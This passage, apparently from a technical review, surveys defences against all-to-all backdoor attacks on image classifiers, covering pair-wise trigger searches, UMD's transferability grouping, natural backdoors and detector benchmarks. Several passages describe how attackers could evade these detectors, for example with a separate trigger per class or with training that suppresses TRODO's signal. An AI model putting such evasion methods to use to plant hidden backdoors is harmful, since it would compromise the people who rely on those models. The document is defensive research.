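All five defences worked well against attacks with a single target. Anti-Backdoor Learning and Fine-Pruning mostly failed with two targets, while V&B and IBD-PSC got worse gradually as the number of targets grew. With ten targets, only Fine-Pruning removed most of the backdoor.

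#### Learning speed

Anti-Backdoor Learning is a defence for training a model on data that may be poisoned. Early in training, it sets aside the images with the lowest loss, on the assumption that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. It later trains the model to unlearn those images. The assumption usually holds for all-to-one attacks but not for all-to-all ones. With ten targets, the poisoned images had the higher loss, so the method would mostly set aside clean images.

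Wu and colleagues offer a related explanation for the fast learning. In a single-target attack that blended a faint pattern over the whole image, they found that the poisoned images pushed the network's weights in more similar directions than the clean images did. They attribute this to the shared target class. An all-to-all attack has no shared target, so its poisoned images should push the weights in less similar directions.

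Learning speed can be an unreliable sign of poisoning even with one target. Wu and colleagues found that networks sometimes learned images with a small patch more slowly than clean ones. In another single-target attack that kept the poisoned images' correct labels, the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside were all clean when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set and all poisoned when the attacker poisoned 10%.

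The method can also succeed against many targets when the attacker poisons very few images. With ten targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, it reduced the attack's success rate from 43.8% to 2.3%. At 0.6%, the attack still succeeded on 44.1% of triggered images after the defence. Perhaps the defence works at 0.2% because a backdoor learned from only about ten examples per class pair is easily lost during the defence's further training. Learning speed doesn't explain the result, since a network should be especially slow to learn a mapping from so few examples.

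#### Amplification

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are designed to flag individual triggered inputs while a model is in use. SCALE-UP multiplies the image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, so it needs no access to the model's weights. IBD-PSC (2024) multiplies weights in the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and checks whether the model remains confident in its original prediction. Both methods assume that the network responds so strongly to the trigger that amplification leaves the prediction intact, while predictions on clean images change.

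*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* tested this by amplifying more and more batch normalisation layers. Predictions on triggered images remained stable only when there was one target. With more targets, the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's intended class dropped quickly. This makes sense if amplification makes objects harder to recognise. In an all-to-one attack, the network can output the target class without recognising the object, but in an all-to-all attack the target depends on the object's true class. The paper applies the same explanation to SCALE-UP without measuring it separately.

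The figures in the table are a less direct test of these two methods. The paper used each one to pick out 1% of the training images, then trained the model to unlearn them. A high attack success rate after unlearning could mean that the method picked the wrong images or that unlearning a few hundred images was not enough to erase ten different mappings. IBD-PSC's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 35 points for both five and eight targets.

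#### Separate neurons

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly activate and then briefly retrains the network. It assumes the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary classification does not need. The 2025 paper argues that this assumption fails when the backdoor has several targets, because the network must first recognise the true class, and doing so uses the same neurons as ordinary classification.

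The result for ten targets contradicts this explanation. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 5.8%, although the network had to distinguish more source classes than with two or five targets, where the defence failed. With eight targets, the standard deviation was 40 points, so the defence must have worked in some runs and failed in others. At poisoning rates of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, Fine-Pruning also left a lower success rate with ten targets than with five.

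An all-to-all backdoor may still have a separable part, because the network has to detect the trigger before it can change the label. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their all-to-all networks that seemed only to detect the trigger. The 2025 test pruned 20% of the channels in the second layer, which could have removed a trigger detector. This would explain the success with ten targets, but not the failures with two and five. The test also used 10,000 clean images, far more than most defenders in the post-training setting have.

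### Several triggers can be easier to handle than one

The number of targets alone does not explain why the defences fail. The 2025 paper also tested IBD-PSC against a separate-trigger attack, in which patches of different brightness led to different targets, using the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. After the defence, this attack's success rate was below 40% for two, five, eight and ten targets, whereas the success rate with a single shared trigger was below 40% only for two.

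The paper's explanation is that the network still responds very strongly to each separate trigger, as it does in an all-to-one attack. IBD-PSC tests one input at a time, and the number of other triggers in the model makes no difference to that input. Even so, the defence left an attack success rate of 34% in at least one of the four cases, compared with 0.6% for a single target, so separate triggers also made it less effective.

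Separate triggers for many classes defeat outlier tests such as the one in Neural Cleanse, but other detectors can still find the backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tested an attack that plants several triggers with different targets in one model. The older detectors in the comparison tended to do better as the number of triggers grew, which the paper attributes to the attack's larger footprint on the model. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tested CASCADE, a detector for models that learn to match images with captions. It reports that CASCADE needed no changes to accurately detect attacks with several targets, including one that optimises its triggers jointly. Neither result covers a single trigger whose target depends on the source class.

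Attacks with one target class but only some source classes are hard for Neural Cleanse and for other detectors. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, detectors were consistently less accurate on these attacks than on all-to-one attacks with similar poisoning rates, across three datasets with ten clean and ten backdoored models each.

### Adapting the signal to many targets

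Some newer methods keep a signal designed for one target but change how they read it. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) slightly changes a model's weights in whatever way most increases its errors on clean images. In a model with an all-to-one backdoor, these errors tend to land in the target class, while in a clean model they are spread more evenly. *BAN* also increases this difference by using only the features that don't support correct predictions.

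In an all-to-all model, the errors should be spread over all classes, so no class would stand out in the overall total. Xu and colleagues propose looking at each class separately. If the altered model classifies most cats as dogs and most dogs as ships, the errors within each source class are concentrated on one target, even though no target receives an unusual share overall. However, similar classes could cause false alarms, because a clean model with altered weights may also mistake most cats for dogs.

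*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) looks for backdoors in the weights of the final layer. It reports that an all-to-all attack leaves anomalies in the weights for every class, so a detector cannot find the attack by looking for one class that differs from the others.

A repair can also work without identifying the targets. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* describes a detector built for all-to-one attacks, since it checks only the most suspicious class. The paper's repair method makes no assumption about the number of targets. It reduced the average success rate of the all-to-all attack on hand gestures from 63.9% to 16.0%, though it might not work as well on ordinary image classifiers.

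## Searching every source–target pair

Neural Cleanse misses all-to-all attacks because each of its searches uses images of every class except the target, while the trigger moves only one of those classes into the target class. The most direct remedy is to search each source–target pair separately, using only images of the source class. In the four-class example, the defender would look for a patch that makes the model label cats as dogs, another that makes it label cats as ships, and so on for all 12 pairs.

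### Why this repairs the broken premises

A search over a single source–target pair can find the trigger, because the patch only has to work on images from one class. The smallest patch for a backdoor pair is therefore no larger than the trigger.

Clean pairs are also in the majority again, since only K of the K(K − 1) pairs are backdoor pairs, or 10 of 90 for ten classes. The median and the MAD then describe clean pairs, as the outlier test requires. Clean pairs lose this majority in models with very few classes, since three of the six pairs in a three-class model are backdoor pairs. They also lose it if the attacker plants a separate trigger for every class, because together those triggers make every pair a backdoor pair.

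The search must also use a lower success-rate threshold than the 99% used in Neural Cleanse, because an all-to-all trigger rarely works more often than the model classifies clean inputs correctly. In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues recommend a threshold not clearly above the model's clean accuracy, and they use 90%.

### Three versions of the pair search

Wang and colleagues proposed a pairwise version of Neural Cleanse in their original paper. It computes a patch for each source–target pair and applies the same outlier test to the patch norms. They tried it on one MNIST model with a single backdoored pair and report that detection and repair both succeeded, but they give no figures and leave a detailed evaluation to future work.

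PT-RED, from 2019, searches for additive triggers. For each pair, it starts with a pattern of zeros and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the average probability of the target class, stopping once 80% of the source images are misclassified as the target. It then takes the reciprocal of each pattern's size, so small patterns give large values, and fits a probability distribution to the values for clean pairs. PT-RED assumes a single target, so at most K − 1 pairs can belong to the attack, and it leaves the K − 1 largest values out of the fit. It then calculates how likely the largest value would be if no pair had a backdoor, and flags the model if the probability is below 5%.

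The PT-RED paper tested the pair search by planting the same faint chessboard pattern in two groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models, with nine source classes in one group and one in the other. Neural Cleanse, with its usual penalty on patch size, detected all 25 attacks with nine source classes but only four of the 25 with one. PT-RED detected all 25 attacks in the first group and 23 in the second, and it flagged none of 25 clean models.

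An all-to-all attack violates PT-RED's assumption of a single target, but only slightly. With ten classes there are ten backdoor pairs, and the fit leaves out nine values, so at most one backdoor pair distorts it. This alone probably does not explain why PT-RED caught only 40% of the all-to-all models in the 2023 comparison. Many of those models had patch triggers, and the 2019 paper reports that the additive search does not work on patches. But PT-RED also missed all ten Imagenette models, which had additive triggers.

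K-Arm treats each trigger search as an "arm", a term from the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A ten-class model has 100 arms, ten for triggers that work on every class and 90 for triggers that work on a single source–target pair. K-Arm gives each arm two rounds of optimisation, then picks one arm at a time for another round. It usually picks the arm with the best score for small or fast-shrinking patches, but 30% of the time it picks at random, so a backdoor pair that starts badly can still catch up.

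To save more time, K-Arm can first discard unpromising pairs. It keeps a pair only if the target class is among the model's top 25% of scores for at least 90% of the source images. The reasoning is that training on triggered cat images labelled "dog" also raises the "dog" score of ordinary cat images. On models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* reports that this step cut the average scan from 1,773 seconds to 138 and lowered accuracy from 79% to 78%. Neural Cleanse needed over 30,000 seconds per model to search all the pairs.

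### The cost of searching all pairs

The face recogniser that took Neural Cleanse 5.2 hours to scan has 1,283 × 1,282 = 1,644,806 source–target pairs. At the same 14.6 seconds per search, scanning every pair would take about 278 days.

A pair search can be cheaper because it uses images of only one class. Suppose the defender has N images per class and every search takes T steps. Neural Cleanse runs K searches with (K − 1)N images each, while the pair version runs K(K − 1) searches with N images each. Both process the same total:

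K(K − 1)NT

In the PT-RED experiments, the pair search took 698 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues explain that moving images from one class to a target class usually takes fewer steps than moving images from nine.

The saving is smaller if the original search uses only a sample of the images from the other classes, as a defender with 1,283 classes might do. Very small batches also use a graphics processor inefficiently. The full *UMD* procedure, which searches every pair for both patches and additive triggers, took about 0.3 hours per model on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on traffic signs and 4.3 hours on Imagenette, whose images are larger. The traffic-sign time is equivalent to five seconds per pair. At that rate, searching the face recogniser would still take about 95 days.

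For an all-to-all attack, however, the defender should only need to choose one source class and search its K − 1 possible targets. Every class is a source, so one of those targets must be the attacker's. For the face recogniser, this means 1,282 searches, or 5.2 hours at 14.6 seconds each. This search also finds an all-to-one attack unless the chosen class is the attack's target. It misses attacks on a few source classes if the chosen class is not among them, so a defender worried about those attacks too has to search from more source classes.

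### Divide and conquer

Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation needed to search pairs from a factor of K to a factor of log K. They do not say how the algorithm would divide the classes, which matters for an all-to-all attack.

For a given target, a defender could split the other classes in half, search for a patch that moves each half into the target, and keep dividing the half with the smaller patch. In an all-to-all attack, only one source class has a shortcut to each target, so the search cannot find the small patch until it has isolated that class. Before then, the patch sizes do not reliably show which half contains that class. This method suits attacks in which the trigger works on most source classes, but Neural Cleanse can often detect those anyway.

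Splitting the target classes works better in principle. The defender takes images of one source class s and searches for a patch that moves them into any class in a group. If the group contains the attacker's target G(s), the trigger is enough to do this, however large the group is. Finding G(s) among 1,282 candidates would take 11 rounds of halving, with two searches per round. But groups without G(s) also become easier to reach, because the patch only has to move each image into its nearest class in the group. The method therefore depends on the trigger being smaller than any patch that moves the images into a group without G(s).

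### Natural backdoors

Even with unlimited computing time, pair searches would still find natural backdoors in clean models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural triggers that made one clean model classify every cat in the test as a bird. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors to biases in simple image features. For example, if one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may identify anyone wearing them as that person.

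Images of one class are especially easy to turn into a similar class. Tao and colleagues computed a patch for each of the 90 source–target pairs in a clean CIFAR-10 model. Turning cars into ships took 75 pixels, but turning cats into dogs took only 22. Neural Cleanse's original search would not reveal this weakness, because its patch for "dog" must also work on cars, which alone took 63 pixels. A pairwise search does reveal it, and can therefore flag a clean model as backdoored.

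The 90 published sizes have a median of 45 pixels and a MAD of 7. The smallest, 22 pixels, therefore has an anomaly index of 23 / 10.4, or about 2.2. This exceeds Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2, so the method would flag this clean model. Three pairs share that size: cat to dog, frog to bird, and ship to aeroplane.

Now suppose an attacker adds an all-to-all backdoor with a nine-pixel trigger, using the map in which each class moves to the next. If ten norms fall to 9 and the rest stay the same, the largest index rises only to 2.4, because the MAD grows to 10. Using reciprocals, as PT-RED and *UMD* do, separates the two models much better:

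| Outlier test | Threshold | Largest index, clean model | Largest index, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reciprocals of norms | 3.25 | 4.0 | 12.3 |

The second threshold comes from *UMD*'s formula for 90 values and a 5% false alarm rate. It is higher because more comparisons produce more outliers by chance, but the clean model still exceeds it.

Two of the pair-search methods include a correction for natural backdoors. PT-RED can adjust for pairs that the model already confuses. If the model labels some ordinary cats as dogs, PT-RED estimates how large a change would account for those errors and adds this to the size of the cat-to-dog pattern. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes can be very similar even though the model rarely confuses them, and the correction does not help then.

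K-Arm compares the two directions of each pair. If cats and dogs are merely similar, a small patch should turn either into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. This check raised K-Arm's average accuracy on the TrojAI models from 78% to 89%. But natural backdoors can be asymmetric too. In the clean model that Tao and colleagues measured, turning ships into aeroplanes took 22 pixels and the reverse took 49. An attacker could also choose an all-to-all map that swaps classes in pairs, so that the trigger turns cats into dogs and dogs into cats. The backdoor pairs would look symmetrical, like natural ones.

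### Testing pair norms on real models

The simplified version of *UMD*, which used only pair norms, flagged every model it was tested on, attacked or clean. It applied the outlier test to the reciprocals of all 90 norms and flagged a model if any pair exceeded the threshold. The models were all trained on CIFAR-10. Ten were clean, and 40 had additive triggers and two, five, eight or ten backdoor pairs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% did not change the result. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an even higher threshold might separate attacked models from clean ones, but a defender without labelled models would not know where to set it.

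Norms were also an imperfect guide to the attacker's pairs. In the all-to-all models, the ten highest-scoring pairs included only 72% of the real backdoor pairs on average. The rest of the ten were clean pairs, so some natural backdoors looked more suspicious than planted ones.

A second simplified version added a check based on transferability, how often the trigger computed for one pair also works on another. It kept a suspicious pair only if the pair's best two-way transferability with any other pair ranked among the top ten in the model. It also caught all 40 attacks, but still flagged six of the ten clean models, or three at the 99.9% level.

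This is probably because the check ranks pairs, so every model has ten top pairs, whether or not their triggers transfer well. High transferability between two pairs is also weak evidence of an attack, because a patch with features typical of dogs may make a model classify both cats and horses as dogs without any planted trigger.

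## Testing whether pairs share a trigger

Searching every source–target pair in a ten-class model produces 90 patches, and their sizes alone don't reveal which ones exploit a planted backdoor. *UMD* also tests whether a patch computed for one pair works on others. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger activates all ten backdoor pairs, so a patch computed for one of them should also work on the other nine. Natural backdoors don't share a trigger. A patch that resembles a dog's snout may make the model label cats as dogs, but there is no reason it should also make the model label ships as trucks.

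### Transferability between class pairs

The method compares two class pairs, a and b, by applying the trigger computed for a to images from b's source class. The transferability from a to b is the share of these images that the model assigns to b's target class:

TR(a → b) = P(f(δₐ(x)) = target of b), for images x from the source class of b

Here δₐ(x) is the image x with a's trigger added, and f is the model's prediction.

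In the four-class example, the attacker's trigger makes the model label cats as dogs and dogs as ships. Suppose the defender computes a trigger for the cat-to-dog pair and adds it to images of dogs. If this is the attacker's trigger, the model labels the dogs as ships, so transferability to the dog-to-ship pair is high. If it is a snout-like pattern instead, the model still labels the dogs as dogs, and transferability is close to zero.

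Xiang and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that transferability distinguishes backdoor pairs from other pairs. For example, if the attacker's trigger always works and the search for each backdoor pair recovers it exactly, the transferability between any two backdoor pairs is 1. The trigger's transferability to a clean pair with the same source class as a backdoor pair is then 0, because the trigger sends all images from that class to the attacker's target.

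Real triggers sometimes fail, but the argument still mostly holds. The patches planted on CIFAR-10 in the all-to-all attacks worked on 91.4% of images on average. The model gives each image only one label, so it can put at most 8.6% of the triggered images in classes other than their targets. In an all-to-all attack, every clean pair shares its source class with a backdoor pair. So if the attacker's trigger works about equally well on every source class, it transfers poorly to every clean pair.

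Transfers in the opposite direction, from clean pairs to backdoor pairs, are harder to rule out. A dog-like pattern computed for the clean pair ship to dog may also turn cats into dogs, and cat to dog is one of the attacker's pairs. But only one backdoor pair in an all-to-all attack has dog as its target. If the pattern sends images only to "dog", it cannot work on the other nine backdoor pairs of a ten-class model, so its average transferability across all ten is at most 0.1.

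In an all-to-one attack, all backdoor pairs share a target, so a pattern that resembles the target class can transfer to all of them without using the trigger. Having many targets therefore makes a shared trigger easier to recognise, even though it defeats Neural Cleanse.

The argument depends on the search finding the attacker's trigger or something that acts like it. If the searches for different backdoor pairs return different natural patterns, those patterns may not transfer.

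### Why fewer images can help

A search that uses more images is more likely to find a trigger containing general features of the target class. These features can transfer between clean pairs, especially pairs with the same target. UMD's additive search uses ten images per class by default, but Xiang and colleagues found that UMD did even better with fewer, as long as it had more than one. A patch computed for a few images may exploit details peculiar to them and fail on others, while the attacker's trigger should work on most images of every source class.

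The suggested way to choose the number of images is to compute all the transferabilities and count the high ones. An all-to-all attack on ten classes should produce 10 × 9 = 90 high values out of 8,010, one for each ordered combination of two backdoor pairs. The defender starts with at least about 15 images per class. If more than 180 values are high, the defender halves the number of images and repeats the searches. The defender still needs a threshold to decide which values count as high.

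UMD was less sensitive to the success rate that the search requires. Xiang and colleagues report that it worked similarly well at every rate below 100% that they tried.

### Choosing the group

UMD next looks for a group of pairs in which each pair's trigger works on the other pairs in the group but not on the pairs outside it. The group must contain at least two pairs, and no two of them may share a source class, since one trigger cannot send the same images to two targets. For a model with K classes, the group therefore contains at most K pairs.

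Each possible group C gets a score, H(C), computed from mutual transferability, which takes both directions between two pairs into account:

H(C) = (lowest average mutual transferability of any member with the other members) − (highest average mutual transferability of any outside pair with the members)

The first term is high if all pairs in the group share a trigger, and the second is low if no pair outside the group shares it.

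In the four-class example, the correct group consists of cat to dog, dog to ship, ship to truck, and truck to cat. Suppose the transferability is 0.9 between any two of these pairs and 0.05 between any of them and an outside pair. Each member averages 0.9 with the other three, and each outside pair averages 0.05 with the members, so

H = 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

Now suppose one outside pair, truck to ship, is a natural backdoor with a transferability of 0.1 to and from each backdoor pair. The correct group's score drops slightly, to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If truck to ship replaces truck to cat in the group, it becomes the weakest member, with an average of 0.1. The excluded pair, truck to cat, still transfers well to three of the four members, so its average is

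(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7

and the score falls to

H = 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6

The natural backdoor may have the smallest patch in the model, but H does not depend on patch size. Leaving a backdoor pair out of the group also lowers H. If the group contains only three of the four backdoor pairs, they still average 0.9 with each other, but the fourth pair also averages 0.9 with them, so H is 0.

Checking every group is infeasible unless the model has very few classes. A group can pair each source class with any of K − 1 targets or leave it out, which gives K^K possible groups, or ten billion for ten classes and about 10⁷⁰ for the 43 traffic signs. UMD therefore uses an approximate search, which can get stuck on a group that is only locally the best. To reduce this risk, Xiang and colleagues run the search from five starting points and keep the highest-scoring group.

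### Testing the size of the group's triggers

Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so UMD also tests whether that group's triggers are unusually small. It takes the reciprocal of each trigger's norm, so small triggers give large values. It then computes the median and MAD using only the pairs outside the group, and measures how far the group's values lie above that median.

Leaving the group out prevents the backdoor pairs from widening the range that counts as normal. Suppose the four backdoor pairs in the four-class model have norms of 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the eight clean pairs have norms of 30, 34, 38, 42, 46, 50, 55 and 60. The table shows how unusual the reciprocals of three of these norms are, depending on which pairs set the normal range.

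| Pair | Index using all 12 pairs | Index using the 8 outside pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor pair, norm 9 | 6.4 | 14.6 |
| Backdoor pair, norm 12 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| Clean pair, norm 30 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The backdoor pairs stand out in both columns, but much more in the second. This difference matters most in models with few classes, where backdoor pairs make up a large share of all pairs.

The threshold depends on the number of outside pairs. More pairs produce more extreme values by chance, so UMD sets the threshold z at the level that the largest of n normally distributed values stays below with a probability of 95%:

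Φ(z)ⁿ = 0.95

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The threshold is about 2.5 for the eight outside pairs in the four-class example, 3.2 for the 80 pairs in a ten-class model, and 4.0 for the 1,763 pairs in an all-to-all traffic-sign model.

The test assumes that the group's triggers would be no smaller than the others in a clean model, but this may not hold. A class that is easy to reach can have several small patches with similar features. Those patches would transfer to one another, so UMD could group them and flag the group because the patches are small.

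### Detection of all-to-all attacks

The 2023 comparison of detectors also covered UMD. Xiang and colleagues ran UMD twice on each model, once with the patch search from Neural Cleanse and once with the additive search from PT-RED, and counted the model as flagged if either run flagged it. The table gives the percentages of models flagged. The partial attacks affect only some source classes, each with its own target. The last column gives the share of the attacker's pairs that UMD identified in the all-to-all models it flagged.

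| Images | Clean | All-to-one | Partial attacks | All-to-all | Pairs identified, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 85 to 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 95 | 80 to 90 | 100 | 86 |
| Imagenette | 20 | 90 | 75 to 80 | 100 | 65 |

UMD flagged 49 of the 50 all-to-all models. K-Arm, the next best detector, flagged 32, even though Xiang and colleagues had chosen its thresholds using labelled models. K-Arm did slightly better on all-to-one attacks, flagging 58 of 60 models compared with 55 for UMD.

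The detection rate was also higher for all-to-all attacks (98%) than for partial attacks (85%). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. It fits the argument about source classes, because in a partial attack the attacker specifies no wrong label for some classes. The trigger may affect those classes unpredictably, which would make the group's boundary less clear.

UMD's false alarm rate is less certain. The method flagged four of 30 clean models (13%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. Each run allows for a 5% false alarm rate, so two independent runs should produce at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of clean models.

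The grouping step still greatly reduced false positives on CIFAR-10. The version of UMD that compared only trigger norms flagged all ten clean models as backdoored, while the full method flagged one.

UMD flagged all ten all-to-all models on Imagenette but identified only 65% of their backdoor pairs. Xiang and colleagues attribute the missing pairs to natural backdoors. A few errors in the group don't necessarily prevent detection, because the small trigger for each correctly identified pair still works on the other correct pairs. These errors matter more when the defender tries to repair the model.

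### Repairing the identified pairs

Xiang and colleagues adapted the repair method from Neural Cleanse to the pairs that UMD identified, adding each reverse-engineered trigger only to images from the pair's source class. The table shows the average results for the CIFAR-10 models in which UMD detected an attack.

| Backdoor pairs | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
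|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.1 | 1.4 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 1.4 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| 8 | 91.2 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 89.9 | 11.2 | 93.7 | 91.9 |

The repair removed most of the all-to-all backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Neural Cleanse's repair left the attack success rate at 86.4% in the ten-target test described earlier, although that test used different models and a different trigger.

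The remaining 11.2% is too high to come from ordinary classification errors, since a clean model would rarely mistake an image for the particular class the attacker assigned to it. Pairs that UMD missed may explain some of it. If the repair had no effect on a missed pair, that pair would contribute about nine percentage points to the success rate of a ten-pair attack. But retraining on the other pairs probably weakens the model's response to the shared trigger, so a missed pair may contribute less.

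### Triggers that are not fixed patterns

The main tests used patches and additive patterns, the two kinds of trigger that the searches are designed to find. WaNet, which warps the image, fits neither kind, and nor does an attack that blends another image into the original, at least when the blend covers most of the picture. For these attacks, Xiang and colleagues kept the rest of UMD the same but used a more general search, which adds a pattern to the signals in an internal layer of the network instead of to the pixels.

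With this search, UMD flagged nine of ten all-to-all models with WaNet triggers and nine of ten with blended triggers. Its detection rates on the partial attacks ranged from 80% to 100%. So a trigger whose pixel changes differ from image to image can still look like a common pattern inside the network.

A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would want to run all three searches, but this would produce more false alarms. If each search had a 5% false alarm rate and the searches were independent, about 14% of clean models would fail at least one.

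UMD also detected all ten models with a sample-specific trigger, an almost invisible pattern that differs from image to image. It did worst on a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, flagging only six of ten models. Both attacks had a single target class because they are hard to adapt to several, so the results show how UMD handles unusual triggers but not how it performs on all-to-all attacks.

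### More than one trigger, or only one pair

An attacker can also break the assumption that all backdoor pairs share a trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested an attack that used three random patches per model, each sending images of all classes to its own target. They extended UMD to pick five groups of pairs in turn and to estimate the normal range of trigger sizes from the remaining pairs. Across ten models, this version identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly flagged two other groups.

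This extension should fail as the number of triggers grows. Three triggers connect 27 of the 90 pairs in a ten-class model, which leaves 63 clean pairs, enough for comparison. If every class has its own trigger, no clean pairs remain for estimating a normal size, so the defender would again need an absolute size limit.

An attack with only one source class and one target is the other extreme. UMD always puts at least two pairs in its group, so in theory it should miss such an attack, yet it flagged eight of ten models. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, the trigger's unintended effect on other source classes. Those classes form accidental pairs with the target, and UMD can group these with the intended pair because they share its trigger.

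An attacker who knows about UMD could exploit this dependence by giving each source class its own trigger and one wrong label, and by training the network to ignore each trigger on all the other classes. There would then be no reason to expect one backdoor pair's trigger to transfer to another. However, the attacker would have to know an image's true class to choose the right trigger, which an ordinary all-to-all attack doesn't require.

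Choosing better target classes is less likely to help an attacker evade UMD, because the backdoor pairs would still share a trigger. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* assigns each group of source classes a target that looks very different, and tests this attack against six defences, but not UMD. Ordinary patches for such dissimilar pairs should be larger than average, so a small trigger might even stand out more.

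### The number of comparisons

UMD has to test each class pair's trigger on every other pair, which requires 8,010 tests for 10 classes and about 3.3 million for 43. These tests take less computation than their number suggests, because the defender can add a trigger to images of all classes once, record the predicted labels, and use them to calculate the trigger's transferability to every other pair.

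With ten images per class, this takes 9,000 predictions for a ten-class model and about 777,000 for the traffic-sign model. At an assumed 10,000 predictions per second, the traffic-sign comparisons would take a little over a minute, while Xiang and colleagues report 2.5 hours for the full procedure. Computing the triggers therefore takes most of the time for these models.

Both parts become impractical for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Testing its 1.64 million triggers would take about 21 billion predictions, or 24 days at the same speed, in addition to months of searching. A full table of transferabilities would have 2.7 trillion entries.

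A defender worried only about all-to-all attacks could again limit the search, but to a few source classes instead of one, so that there are pairs to compare. For the face recogniser, three source classes would take 3,846 searches, and three of the pairs searched would share a trigger. But a group that small could more easily be confused with a few natural backdoors.

### An independent test

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) criticises UMD as limited to specific types of attack and to single trigger patterns. Xiang and colleagues' results with warped images and three triggers partly counter this criticism, but those tests used only ten models per attack and one dataset, CIFAR-10.

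Mirzaei and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test their own detector, TRODO. They used five datasets and eight attacks, several of which have triggers that are neither fixed patches nor fixed additive patterns. For each dataset and each mapping (all-to-one or all-to-all), they tested 160 attacked and 160 clean models. The table shows each detector's percentage accuracy, averaged over the datasets. For the last column, the attacker also trained the models to resist adversarial examples.

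| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| K-Arm | 65.0 | 54.2 | 47.7 |
| UMD | 75.4 | 76.1 | 57.7 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

UMD was about equally accurate on both mappings, as expected from its design, and it was the best of the older detectors on all-to-all attacks. But its accuracy was much lower than in the original tests. On CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues report 74.6%, whereas the original results correspond to 92.5% on equal numbers of all-to-all and clean models. The wider range of triggers may explain much of the difference.

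The accuracy figures for some detectors are hard to interpret. Half the models were clean, so a detector that labeled every model clean would have scored 50%. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1%. If accuracy means the share of models classified correctly, Neural Cleanse was wrong on more than three quarters of the models and flagged at least 54% of the clean ones. The ranking of the detectors is probably more reliable than the figures.

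UMD also did badly on adversarially trained models. This appears to conflict with results from the TrojAI contests, where such training made trigger search easier by making clean classes harder to reach. A model that resists small changes may also be less sensitive to faint triggers, which would make them harder to find.

UMD's accuracy on models from TrojAI rounds 0 to 4 was between 57% and 80%, and K-Arm was more accurate in all five rounds. UMD took more than five hours per model in every round, and more than 25 hours in round 4, while K-Arm took less than half an hour. TrojAI's image triggers each lead to a single target class, so UMD's ability to handle many targets was of little use.

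### Later detectors

TRODO starts with images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as heavily distorted photographs, and changes each one slightly to raise the model's confidence in its top prediction. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a backdoor leaves "blind spots", regions where the model is confident about images unlike its ordinary training data. The same small change should therefore raise confidence more in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Because TRODO doesn't search for a trigger or compare class pairs, it doesn't depend on the attacker's map and is much faster than UMD, taking about two minutes per model in TrojAI round 4.

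An attacker who controls the training can weaken this signal. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep the increase in confidence small, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-all attacks dropped from 87.5% to 75.9%, about the same as UMD's score against attackers who did not try to evade it. The same training lowered TRODO's accuracy on all-to-one attacks only from 90.7% to 87.1%.

*DISTIL* (2025) also searches over source–target pairs, but it computes the triggers with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It steers each step towards a pattern that makes the classifier output the target class. Clean images from the source class are optional. *DISTIL* reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than alternative methods on models from BackdoorBench. A better trigger search could also improve UMD, since its grouping step works with any method that computes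 a trigger for each class pair.

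## Testing a class or a model against a fixed threshold

Comparing classes within a model works only if enough of them are clean. A detector can avoid this requirement by comparing each class, or the model as a whole, with a fixed threshold. An attacker can't shift such a threshold by adding targets, but to set it, the defender needs another way to know what a clean model looks like. The threshold replaces only the outlier test, so it can't help if the measurement misses the trigger, as Neural Cleanse's patch search does in an all-to-all attack.

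### Expected transferability

In 2022, Xiang and colleagues proposed a measurement for two-class models, for which the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse is always 0.67. They wanted a threshold that would work for any dataset and would not require clean reference models.

Suppose a model labels medical scans "healthy" or "ill", and the defender has 20 scans of healthy patients. For each scan, the defender computes the smallest change that makes the model label it "ill", applies that change to the other 19 scans, and records the share whose label also changes to "ill". The average of the 20 shares estimates the expected transferability (ET) for the target "ill".

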